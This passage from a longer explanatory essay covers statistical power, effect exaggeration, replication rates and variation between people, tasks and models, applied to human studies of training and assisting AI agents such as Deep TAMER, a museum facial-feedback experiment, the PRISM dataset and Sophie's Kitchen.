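*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. After piloting the study with volunteers, the researchers concluded that pursuing statistical power, or any formal hypothesis test, made no sense for such studies. They recommend instead describing in detail how AI changes what participants do, because they think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

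The two positions conflict less once it's clear what kind of claim a study is meant to support. Close observation of a few people can establish that something happens and suggest why, which is often what the second premise lacks. It can't show how large an average effect is or which of two methods works better, and those questions are hard to answer without larger, randomized studies.

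## What small samples can and cannot show

Many studies of how people train simple agents have only ten or so people in each group. A study that small can easily miss an effect that exists, and when it does find one, its estimate of the effect's size is usually too large. Both problems matter for the first premise of the transfer argument, that the effect is real.

### Power and exaggeration

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually count an effect as detected, or "statistically significant", when the p-value is below 0.05.

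Suppose researchers compare two methods of learning from human feedback, with nine trainers using each. Within each group, the agents' final scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the better method really adds 10 points on average. The standardized difference is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

The observed difference will vary by chance from one run of the experiment to the next. On the standardized scale, the typical size of that variation (the standard error) is

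$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 0.47.$$

With 18 people in total, a difference has to be at least 2.12 standard errors from zero to be significant. That is $2.12 \times 0.47 \approx 1.0$ standard deviation, or roughly 20 points. If the true gain is 10 points, the experiment will produce a difference that large only about 17% of the time, and the significant estimates will be about two and a half times too large on average.

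If six teams run this experiment, about one should get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers will see a single study that reports at least double the true effect, even though nobody acted dishonestly.

With 64 trainers in each group, power rises to 80%, the usual target in medical research. The threshold for significance falls to about 0.35, so estimates below the true value can now pass it too, and most of the exaggeration disappears. The numbers depend heavily on how large the true effect is:

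| True standardized difference | Power with nine per group | Least exaggeration in a significant result with the right sign | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 5 times | 394 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2 times | 64 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.25 times | 26 |
| 1.5 | 85% | None | 9 |

This way of thinking about small studies comes largely from Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), which recommends asking how often a significant result would have the wrong sign and by what factor it would overstate the effect on average. For normally distributed estimates, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become common below about 10%. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is only 12%.

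Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people that reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on sex ratios at birth suggests that any true difference is well under one point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and overstate the effect 25-fold on average.

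These calculations require a guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist should come from outside the study. A team that got a significant difference of 1.0 in the nine-against-nine experiment and calculated its power from that figure would conclude that it had about a 50% chance of getting a significant result, when its real chance was 17%.

Low power is common in published research. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues found that average power in neuroscience was very low, and warned that this leads to exaggerated effects and poor reproducibility. Replication Index's *Power Failure in Neuroscience* (2014) gives the median as 21%, across 730 studies in 49 meta-analyses. Button and colleagues calculated each study's power from its sample size and the effect estimated by its meta-analysis. Since published effects tend to be too large, the true figure may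 be lower.

### Which claims of Deep TAMER survive

Deep TAMER has the same design as the worked example. Warnell and colleagues compared nine people who used Deep TAMER with nine who used the original TAMER. They write that the Deep TAMER agents "significantly outperformed" the original TAMER agents, but don't report a statistical test.

Deep TAMER probably does outperform the original method despite the small sample, because the difference looks very large. All nine Deep TAMER trainers produced an agent that could play, while the original method failed to learn a useful policy in the time allowed. Eighteen agents can be divided into two groups of nine in 48,620 ways, and only two of those put every agent in one group above every agent in the other. If the methods were equally good, the chance of such a complete split would be 1 in 24,310. The actual split may have been less complete, since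 Warnell and colleagues show a separate learning curve for each Deep TAMER trainer but only an average for the original method.

It's harder to tell why Deep TAMER won. It replaced a linear model with a deep network, changed how the software matched feedback to individual moves, and let the agent learn repeatedly from stored feedback. Warnell and colleagues attribute the original method's failure to its linear model, which is plausible because the agents had to learn from raw game images. But the experiment changed all three at once, so a larger sample wouldn't separate their effects.

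The finding that the standard algorithms failed is also reliable. It hardly depends on the sample of people, and other researchers had found that these algorithms still couldn't play Bowling well after 50 to 100 million training steps.

Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 30% to 93%. If each agent had only an even chance of beating its trainer, six or more would do so in a quarter of such experiments. The measure of each trainer's ability was also noisy because it came from just two games. All nine trainers produced a playable agent, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about a third.

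The weakest claim is that spreading feedback evenly works better than concentrating it on recent moves. With nine trainers against eight, the difference would have to be slightly more than one standard deviation to be significant, and again no test is reported. The evidence for the delay in the trainers' feedback is stronger. With roughly 1,000 signals from each trainer, the data can show quite precisely when these nine people responded in this game, but not nearly as well whether a change to the software improved the average trainer's agent.

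### How often findings replicate

The largest recent test of published findings in social science is the SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For one part of the programme, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). The replications had a median statistical power of 99.6% to detect effects of the size originally reported.

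About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. The rate for psychology was almost identical, at 49.0%. In nearly 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect that went against the original pattern. These replication rates are somewhat higher than that of the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which repeated 100 psychology studies and judged 39 of the replications successful.

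Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. For two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to standardized differences of about 0.2 and 0.5. If a typical psychological effect is closer to 0.2, an experiment with nine people per group has a 7% chance of detecting it, and about one in seven significant results from such experiments will have the wrong sign. Effects shrank even though the original studies had a median sample of 206, far larger than the samples in most work on interactive learning.

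The replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, so it partly reflects the original success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied the same measures and concluded that one original study and one replication are often not enough to tell whether a finding replicated. When the original studies were corrected for bias, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals.

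A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The replication may have missed a real effect, or the effect may differ between the two groups of people or settings. But an effect that varies for unknown reasons would be hard to extend from a toy task to a frontier system.

No project on this scale seems to exist for studies of people training agents. The closest field with much evidence is human-robot interaction. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022), a review of that field, covers four meta-analyses on subjects such as trust and personal space. The median study in these had between 21 and 37 participants, and researchers often had to divide them between conditions. Most of the effects were small to moderate. Samples are also small in human-computer interaction more broadly. Kelly Caine found that the most common sample size in papers from the 2014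 meeting of CHI, the field's main conference, was 12.

Direct replications of human-robot studies are rare, but Ullman and colleagues doubted their own study of 42 people and repeated it three times, with 140, 200 and 396 participants. Most of the original results disappeared, and they concluded that their main finding had been a false positive. Leichtmann and colleagues describe other failed replications, including one that used a virtual robot and only 38 participants.

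Some results in human-robot interaction have held up. Gunes, Broz and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, discuss a set of replications from a 2020 conference. One found that a known effect of acting alongside a partner also appeared with a robot, in three countries. Another confirmed in Europe that researchers can study reactions to driverless cars by hiding the driver. Researchers often choose to repeat studies that they doubt or want to build on, so these examples can't show how often findings in the field replicate.

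Small replications also have low power. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to test whether a robot's presence changes how well people perform a task. They first tried to reproduce the textbook finding that a human observer's presence does. They found no effect in two studies and abandoned the robot experiments. Their first study had only 25 people working alone and 20 with an observer, which gives about 37% power to detect a medium effect. The result is some evidence against a large effect in those tasks, but they could easily have missed a medium one.

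### Missing data and flexible analysis

A small sample is one of several reasons a published result may be unreliable, and testing many outcomes is another. A researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive, since $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$. Studies of people training agents can measure many outcomes, such as final score, training time, number of signals and satisfaction. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

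The choice of analysis matters even when everyone uses the same data. For another part of SCORE, more than 450 researchers reanalysed data from 100 papers. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within 0.05 of the original standardized effect. Conclusions about the direction of an effect seem to hold up better than conclusions about its size.

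Human-AI research appears to lag behind psychology in letting others make such checks. For *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) read hundreds of experiments on how people make decisions with AI. Fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data, and almost none were preregistered. Collins also emailed many researchers to ask for data and materials. About a fifth, mostly in economics, management and business schools, sent them within a day, but most never replied. This is one reader's experience and not a systematic count, and the papers came from a search for ideas to use in financial services. By comparison, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, found the final dataset fully available for 74.6% of the recent articles they examined in a leading psychology journal.

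Even there, independent teams with access to the data fully reproduced the results of only 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset and 28.4% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty was in working out how the original researchers had cleaned the data and excluded cases.

Experiments with agents and robots also depend on software. Gunes and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. The checkers could build and run the code referred to in only 16 of them, and just one of those 16 programs worked without extensive repairs. Collins doubts that human-AI research will ever have a replication crisis like psychology's, because rebuilding a custom model and interface takes too many resources for anyone to try.

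The research closest to annotators' work has similar problems. The ReproHum project set out to repeat experiments in which people had judged computer-generated text. In 2023 its organisers reported that only 13% of the papers they considered had low enough barriers and enough obtainable information to be candidates for reproduction. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected. These problems are mostly due to poor record-keeping, so they don't show that the judgements were wrong, but they leave other researchers little way to check.

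### When a small study is enough

A small sample of people can still provide a lot of data. In *Small is beautiful* (2018), the psychologists Philip Smith and Daniel Little defend experiments that test a few people over many trials. Such experiments are standard in vision research, where each participant may make thousands of judgements. Researchers can fit a model to each person separately and treat every additional person as a replication. A pattern that appears clearly in every participant isn't an artefact of averaging across people.

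Having each trainer use both methods also raises power. Suppose nine trainers do this in the earlier example, and a trainer's two scores have a correlation of 0.8 because some people are better teachers. The standard deviation of the difference between a person's two scores is $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.8)} \approx 0.63$ on the standardized scale. The standard error of the average difference is then $0.63 / \sqrt{9} \approx 0.21$, less than half the standard error with separate groups. Power rises from 17% to about 55%, and 15 people are enough for 80%.

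Having each participant use both methods works better for one-second judgements than for 15-minute lessons, because a person who has trained one agent is no longer a novice when they start training the second. Researchers can alternate which method comes first, but the comparison will still be biased if practice with one method helps more than practice with the other.

Extra trials also can't replace extra people when the question is about people in general. The roughly 9,000 signals in Deep TAMER came from nine trainers, and we would learn almost nothing about how a tenth would behave by collecting 9,000 more from the same nine. Smith and Little's argument is strongest for basic processes that work in much the same way in everyone. These may include the timing of a button press, but probably not how strict a person is with a learner.

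Small samples are also adequate for detecting very large effects. With nine people per group, a study has about 98% power to detect a standardized difference of 2. Differences that large are unusual in social psychology but less surprising in engineering, where one program may work and another may not work at all. Showing that something can happen takes even fewer people, as long as the observation is reliable.

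In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, the linguist Kerstin Fischer (2020) questions whether statistical power should be a priority. The paper responds to a guide for human-robot experiments whose worked example calls for 64 participants per condition to detect a medium effect with 80% power. Many workplaces don't have 64 employees, and a school class has 20 or 30 children. The requirement would push researchers out of workplaces and schools and into laboratories, where the volunteers tend to be students and staff who already like new technology. Fischer also couldn't think of any human-robot study with that many people per condition, though many smaller ones had taught the field something.

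Fischer adds that many controlled studies wouldn't replicate with other people, tasks or instructions anyway, because researchers don't yet understand the interactions well enough to predict what will happen. If so, recruiting 55 more students for the same task would give a more precise estimate of an effect that may not hold elsewhere. That is a good reason to spend some of the money on observing robots in care homes. It is a weaker defense of small laboratory experiments that report an average effect and a p-value, because they lack both the realism of fieldwork and the precision of a large trial. Most Deep TAMER-style comparisons are experiments of this kind.

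### A large experiment in a museum

A few studies of people training agents have been much larger. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera filmed their faces.

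The visitors were divided among four conditions. Some saw only their own agent's scores, while others also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of the family or friends training beside them. In two conditions, the researchers told visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, but the agent learned only from the keys.

Li and colleagues kept the data of 498 people, 289 of whom had seen the leaderboard. The leaderboard improved the agents' final performance, especially among the best agents. Comparing these 289 people with the other 209 gives an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of about 0.25, whereas a study with nine people per group has the same chance only if the difference is about 1.4. The comparison is somewhat less precise than one with 498 independent participants, because relatives in the same room may train in similar ways and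 influence one another.

As in earlier, smaller experiments, people in all four conditions of the study gave a lot of feedback at first and much less later. Earlier work had also found that competition makes trainers give more feedback, but this study found only a non-significant tendency in that direction, early in training.

The main question was whether an agent could learn from faces. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on two-second clips, each centred on a key press, to predict whether the person had pressed "good" or "bad". Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The network was right 66% of the time in the basic condition and 78% when visitors had both the leaderboard and the instruction to use their faces. The finding that faces carry some information about approval is solid for this game, because there were more than 200,000 key presses and the network was always tested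 on people it hadn't seen in training.

The evidence that an agent can learn from that information is much weaker. Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In three conditions, agents that learned from these predictions did only slightly better than agents that learned from random signals. In the fourth, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the actual "good" and "bad" presses.

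The replay also made the task easier than in real use. The network processed only moments when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish a smile about the agent from one about a joke at the next table. The recorded game had followed the original key presses, so no visitor ever reacted to an agent that was learning from faces. Adding more visitors to the same experiment wouldn't fix either limitation. A live test with even a handful of trainers could show whether an agent can learn from faces at all.

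## Variation between people, tasks and models

A leaderboard helped museum visitors train a Super Mario agent, but it might not have the same effect in another game or on paid annotators. Effects often differ between settings by more than chance would produce, which statisticians call heterogeneity. If researchers know which trait causes the variation and have measured that trait, they can adjust for it with the transport formula. More often they don't know the cause and can only estimate how widely the effect varies.

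### The average effect and the next setting

Suppose many teams compare the same two methods of training an agent, each with its own task and volunteers. Their estimates will differ because of sampling error and because the true effect varies between settings. The between-setting standard deviation, $\tau$, is the standard deviation of the true effects, meaning the effects the teams would find with unlimited participants.

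Let the average effect be 0.4 and $\tau$ be 0.3. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within

$$0.4 \pm 1.96 \times 0.3,$$

or between about $-0.19$ and $0.99$. This range is a 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting of the same sort. Zero is 1.33 standard deviations below the average, so the supposedly worse method is actually better in about 9% of settings.

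Most papers report a confidence interval instead, which concerns only the average. With ten large studies the standard error of the average might be 0.1, for a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The prediction interval also has to be wider than in the ideal case, because the researchers have only estimated the average and $\tau$. The usual formula is

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + SE^2},$$

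where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average, $SE$ its standard error, $k$ the number of studies and $t_{k-2}$ a multiplier that equals 2.31 for ten studies. The result is $-0.33$ to $1.13$. From the same ten studies, a reader could fairly conclude that the first method is better on average and that it might be worse for the reader's own task.

A prediction interval only covers settings like those in the sample. If the sample is ten experiments on Atari games, the interval applies to another Atari game but not to answers to legal questions.

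### Why researchers need to sample tasks

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the common practice in language research of testing many people on a short list of words and then drawing conclusions about words in general. The test words are only a sample of all the words the researchers could have used (Schuurman, 2011). Clark therefore wanted researchers to treat words as a random factor, as they already did with people, and account for chance variation in both samples.

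The same reasoning applies to tasks. Suppose researchers compare two training methods on $T$ tasks, with $n$ new people per group for each task. On the standardized scale, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{2}{nT}}.$$

With a single task, the first term is $\tau^2$ however many people take part. For $\tau = 0.3$, the standard errors are:

| Design | People in total | Standard error |
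|---|---|---|
| One task, 9 people per group | 18 | 0.56 |
| One task, 100 per group | 200 | 0.33 |
| One task, 10,000 per group | 20,000 | 0.30 |
| Ten tasks, 10 per group on each | 200 | 0.17 |

Researchers would learn more about the average task from 200 people spread over ten tasks than from 20,000 people on one. Even if researchers knew $\tau$ and had unlimited participants, an experiment with one task would have only a 27% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4.

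Researchers who use only one task usually leave out the first term because they have no way to estimate it. *The generalizability crisis* argues that this omission is widespread in psychology and can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random factor but seldom do so with stimuli, tasks or research sites.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but each is better on some tasks, again with $\tau = 0.3$. If researchers pick one task and run a standard test, they will find a significant difference about 9% of the time with nine people per group, 40% with 100 and 77% with 1,000. With the larger samples, most of these differences are real for that task. But it would be wrong to present them as facts about the methods in general, and recruiting more people makes this error more likely.

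The Deep TAMER experiment used only one game, so its comparisons between methods may not hold on other tasks, even where the differences were too large to be sampling error. InstructGPT's training data include tens of thousands of prompts but judgements from only about 40 people, so the choice of annotators probably introduces much more error than the choice of prompts.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers repeating an experiment draw new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study used. If researchers repeated Deep TAMER with new trainers but kept Bowling, any peculiarity of that game would affect the new result too.

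### How much effects vary in psychology

Psychologists disagree about how much of the inconsistency between studies is real variation. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, argue that most effects of behavioural interventions depend on context, so results would differ between studies even if none reported a false positive.

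Their main example is Opower, a company that shows households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. In 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households, these comparisons reduced energy use by an average of 2%. The average effect was much smaller after the programme reached another 8 million households. With samples that large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The first communities to join were unusually prosperous and keen on saving energy, and a household with a heated swimming pool can easily cut its use.

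Bryan and colleagues think researchers should look for such moderators, the traits of people or settings that change the size of an effect, partly because moderators give clues to the effect's cause. The Opower pattern suggests that the comparison reminds people of values they already hold, or that it motivates them to make only easy sacrifices. Researchers could test either hypothesis by changing the suspected condition themselves. But few studies record the information needed to form such hypotheses. In a review of 154 studies of "nudges", 98% used convenience samples, and only 18% gave even minimal details about possible moderators.

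However, differences between groups of people seem modest for standard laboratory effects. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Eleven of the effects varied significantly between samples, but only one had a $\tau$ above 0.2, and eight others were near 0.1. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants. Of the effects that were close to zero on average, only one varied significantly, which suggests that few of the failed findings held up in some places but not in others.

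*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports that effect sizes vary more between experimental designs than between populations. The median $\tau$, the standard deviation of true effect sizes across studies, was 0.06 when the same experiment was run in different populations and 0.23 when the same hypothesis was tested with different designs. One source for the second figure is *Competition and moral behavior*, which randomly assigned participants to 45 designs for testing whether competition affects how morally people act. Because assignment was random, differences between populations can't explain why the results varied.

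The gap between 0.06 and 0.23 has large consequences, particularly for small effects:

| Average effect | Between-setting deviation | 95% of true effects | Share with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 (new population) | 0.28 to 0.52 | Almost none |
| 0.4 | 0.23 (new design) | −0.05 to 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 (new population) | 0.08 to 0.32 | Almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.23 (new design) | −0.25 to 0.65 | 19% |

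If interactive learning follows the same pattern, a result from Bowling is more likely to hold for new trainers in Bowling than for the same trainers in another game. Moving from a game to a language model is a larger change than moving between games. The figure for designs is uncertain, though, because it comes from 11 estimates in two papers.

Holzmeister and colleagues also report heterogeneity as a factor, $H$, by which a study's standard error $\sigma$ would have to grow to allow for it:

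$$H = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

The median $H$ was 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs and 4.08 for different analyses of the same data. $H$ increases with study size. With $\tau = 0.23$, it is about 1.1 for studies with nine people per group and 2.5 for studies with 200. Small studies can therefore look consistent only because noise hides the variation between them.

Critics objected that the populations in these studies were too alike, and pointed to an experiment in which $H$ was much higher. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues concede that samples mainly from rich Western countries may understate the variation. They also reanalysed the critics' ten online samples. When they excluded people who had failed attention checks, the highest $H$ fell from 3.2 to 1.6. This removed more than a third of the participants, and smaller samples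 lower $H$, but the smaller sample size alone would have lowered it only to about 2.6. Much of the apparent difference between populations may have come from how many people were paying attention, which a company can partly control by screening annotators.

Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) warn in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* that much reported heterogeneity is noise, which is the opposite of Bryan and colleagues' warning. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged colleagues to find out which treatments suit which people, but by 1975 he had concluded that successive studies of the same treatment kept finding different moderators. In four large replication projects, only one in five claims about moderators replicated, compared with half of the claims about average effects. A review of clinical trials found 117 subgroup effects claimed in abstracts. Other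 researchers had tried to replicate five of these, and none replicated.

Small samples can make an effect seem to vary when it doesn't. If the true effect is 0.4 everywhere and ten teams each test nine people per group, about two teams will find an effect in the wrong direction. If both teams happened to recruit students, someone could then propose an explanation for a difference between students and other people that doesn't exist.

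Testing properly for a moderator takes many more people than testing for an average effect. A study with 64 people per group (128 in total) has 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.5. It would need about 16 times as many people, or just over 2,000, to detect a difference of 0.25 between the effects on novices and on experts, with equal numbers of each. Von Hippel and Schuetze advise researchers to look for moderators only when they have a clear causal reason to expect one and enough data to find it. Researchers should also test the difference between two groups directly, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the true effects are equal.

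The two positions are largely compatible, because an effect can vary a lot between people even when a study of a few dozen is too small to show whom it helps most.

### How people differ in the feedback they give

People who train an agent also respond differently to the same behaviour. In the mid-2010s, Robert Loftin and colleagues studied people training virtual dogs and sorted the trainers by how they responded to right and wrong actions. Some mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. Others punished wrong actions and gave no feedback on right ones. The rest used both rewards and punishments, or little of either.

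Silence therefore means different things from different trainers. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of right actions, punishes 20% of wrong ones and is otherwise silent. Silence then follows 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the chance that an action was wrong, given silence, is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2} = 80\%.$$

If a trainer praises 20% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, silence means an 80% chance that the action was right. A program that ignores silence loses this information, and one that assumes every trainer behaves this way can misinterpret a trainer with different habits. Loftin and colleagues designed learning algorithms that use a trainer's habits to interpret silence.

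One person's feedback habits can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, recommends a "diminishing returns" strategy, in which the trainer praises a good action less as the agent adopts it. Silence then means that good behaviour has become routine. The recommendation is not evidence of how often people train this way.

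An annotator who has to rank several answers can't respond with silence, so this difference has no direct equivalent in RLHF. But annotators can disagree about which answer is better. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, for which the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

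No model was everyone's favorite. In the US sample, people offered the most popular model and three others picked at random would choose the popular one about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation and where participants lived. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial matters and poorly when people could talk about anything, while the opposite was true of claude-2. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher among those in Africa.

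Some of these regional shifts may be noise of the kind von Hippel and Schuetze describe. Kirk and colleagues based the rankings on 1,246 people split across regions, and they found that random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a regional ranking partly reflects what people there discussed. The evidence for personal disagreement is stronger, because the disagreement persisted when people asked almost the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?"

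Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When they drew 100 White people from the US sample instead of a representative 100, the group's choice appeared slightly better for the whole population by average rating but left non-White people worse off.

Disagreement within countries is also substantial. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Some answers reflected traditional or religious values and others secular ones, while some stressed security over self-expression. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but many people clearly preferred one side.

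The 21 language models in the study varied much less. When they wrote in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This restricts what annotators can teach. If every answer to a grieving user is secular, an annotator who would prefer one that mentions faith cannot express that preference. On average across the models, a set of four answers generated in the usual way included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

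Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models to favour particular values. Models fine-tuned on the usual sets of answers beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the more varied sets won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answer sets but can't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

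The researchers used the more varied sets to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Earlier collections like HH lacked this overlap. In HH, 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, but only one person judged each prompt. Without overlap, researchers can't easily tell whether two judgements differ because of the people or because of the prompts.

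A standard reward model doesn't preserve disagreements between annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators always prefer answer A and 40 always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ between the scores. It would fit the same gap if all 100 annotators were unsure and chose A 60% of the time. In the first case, the reward model scores A higher even for the 40 annotators who always prefer B.

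### Combinations of people and AI

Many more experiments have tested how well people make decisions with an AI system's help than how people train one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

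Neither average predicts a new case well. In the comparison with the better partner, real differences between studies accounted for 97.7% of the variation in estimates, and sampling error accounted for the rest. The type of task explained some of the differences. Combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better partner when people chose among fixed options, and 0.19 higher when people created something, such as a text or an image. The second estimate came from only 34 effects and wasn't significantly different from zero.

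It mattered more which partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team in the meta-analysis found both patterns using the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI advice of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
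| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the bird and hotel-review tasks differ in other ways. A researcher who had tested only one of them would have recommended combining human and AI judgment if it was the bird task, but leaving the decision to the AI if it was the hotel-review task.

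The results also varied with the type of AI and the year of publication. Whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. The finding about participants resembles the pattern in psychology, where new participants changed effects less than new designs did. However, these comparisons are between studies that differed in many ways at once, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied one feature at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that much of the variation remains unexplained.

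### When the learner changes

If the value of human involvement depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task, it can change when a developer replaces the model. A person who identifies 81% of birds correctly benefits from advice that is right 73% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person might overrule good advice and make the final answers less accurate than the model's own. An experiment with the earlier model would still be correct about that model.

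People may also carry habits from one model to the next. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from five studies with 1,074 participants in total. In one study, the quality of AI chess advice dropped partway through, and participants' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. The study followed them for only ten trials after the change, too few to show whether they would have recovered fully. A new model, by contrast, is usually better than the old one, but annotators could still keep checking for errors it no longer makes and miss the ones it does.

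The learner is another random factor. An experiment with one model cannot show how much the effect varies between models, just as an experiment with one game cannot show how much it varies between games. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and four ways of adapting them. The more varied sets of answers helped in each case, which makes the finding more credible than a result from one model, although both models belong to the same family.

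Testing several models doesn't justify an ordinary prediction interval for future ones, because the interval assumes that the next model comes from the same distribution. Successive frontier models tend to become more capable, so predicting results for the next one is extrapolation. Researchers can check for a trend by running the same experiment on weaker and stronger models. If an effect shrinks steadily as models improve, its average across past models probably overestimates the effect in the next one.

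## Rewards and punishments as comments on behaviour

People who train a simple agent mostly use reward and punishment to tell it whether it is doing the right thing. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead looks for behaviour that maximizes total reward. This difference rarely matters when the learner makes a single choice, but it can ruin training when the learner takes several steps and the teacher rewards each good one. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for every step towards the house could learn to go inside, or it could learn to pace back and forth outside to get more biscuits.

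### Teaching a virtual cook

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a cake-baking game from the MIT Media Lab. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train Sophie, an agent that at first acted more or less at random in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Sophie could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use them on each other. Participants could drag the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, and click on an object to show that the message was about it, but they couldn't give commands. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked and were paid according to how much of the cake she could then make alone. All but one succeeded.

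On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie, the agent, was still making many mistakes, so its improvement doesn't explain the pattern. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on negative messages because it didn't visibly react to them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

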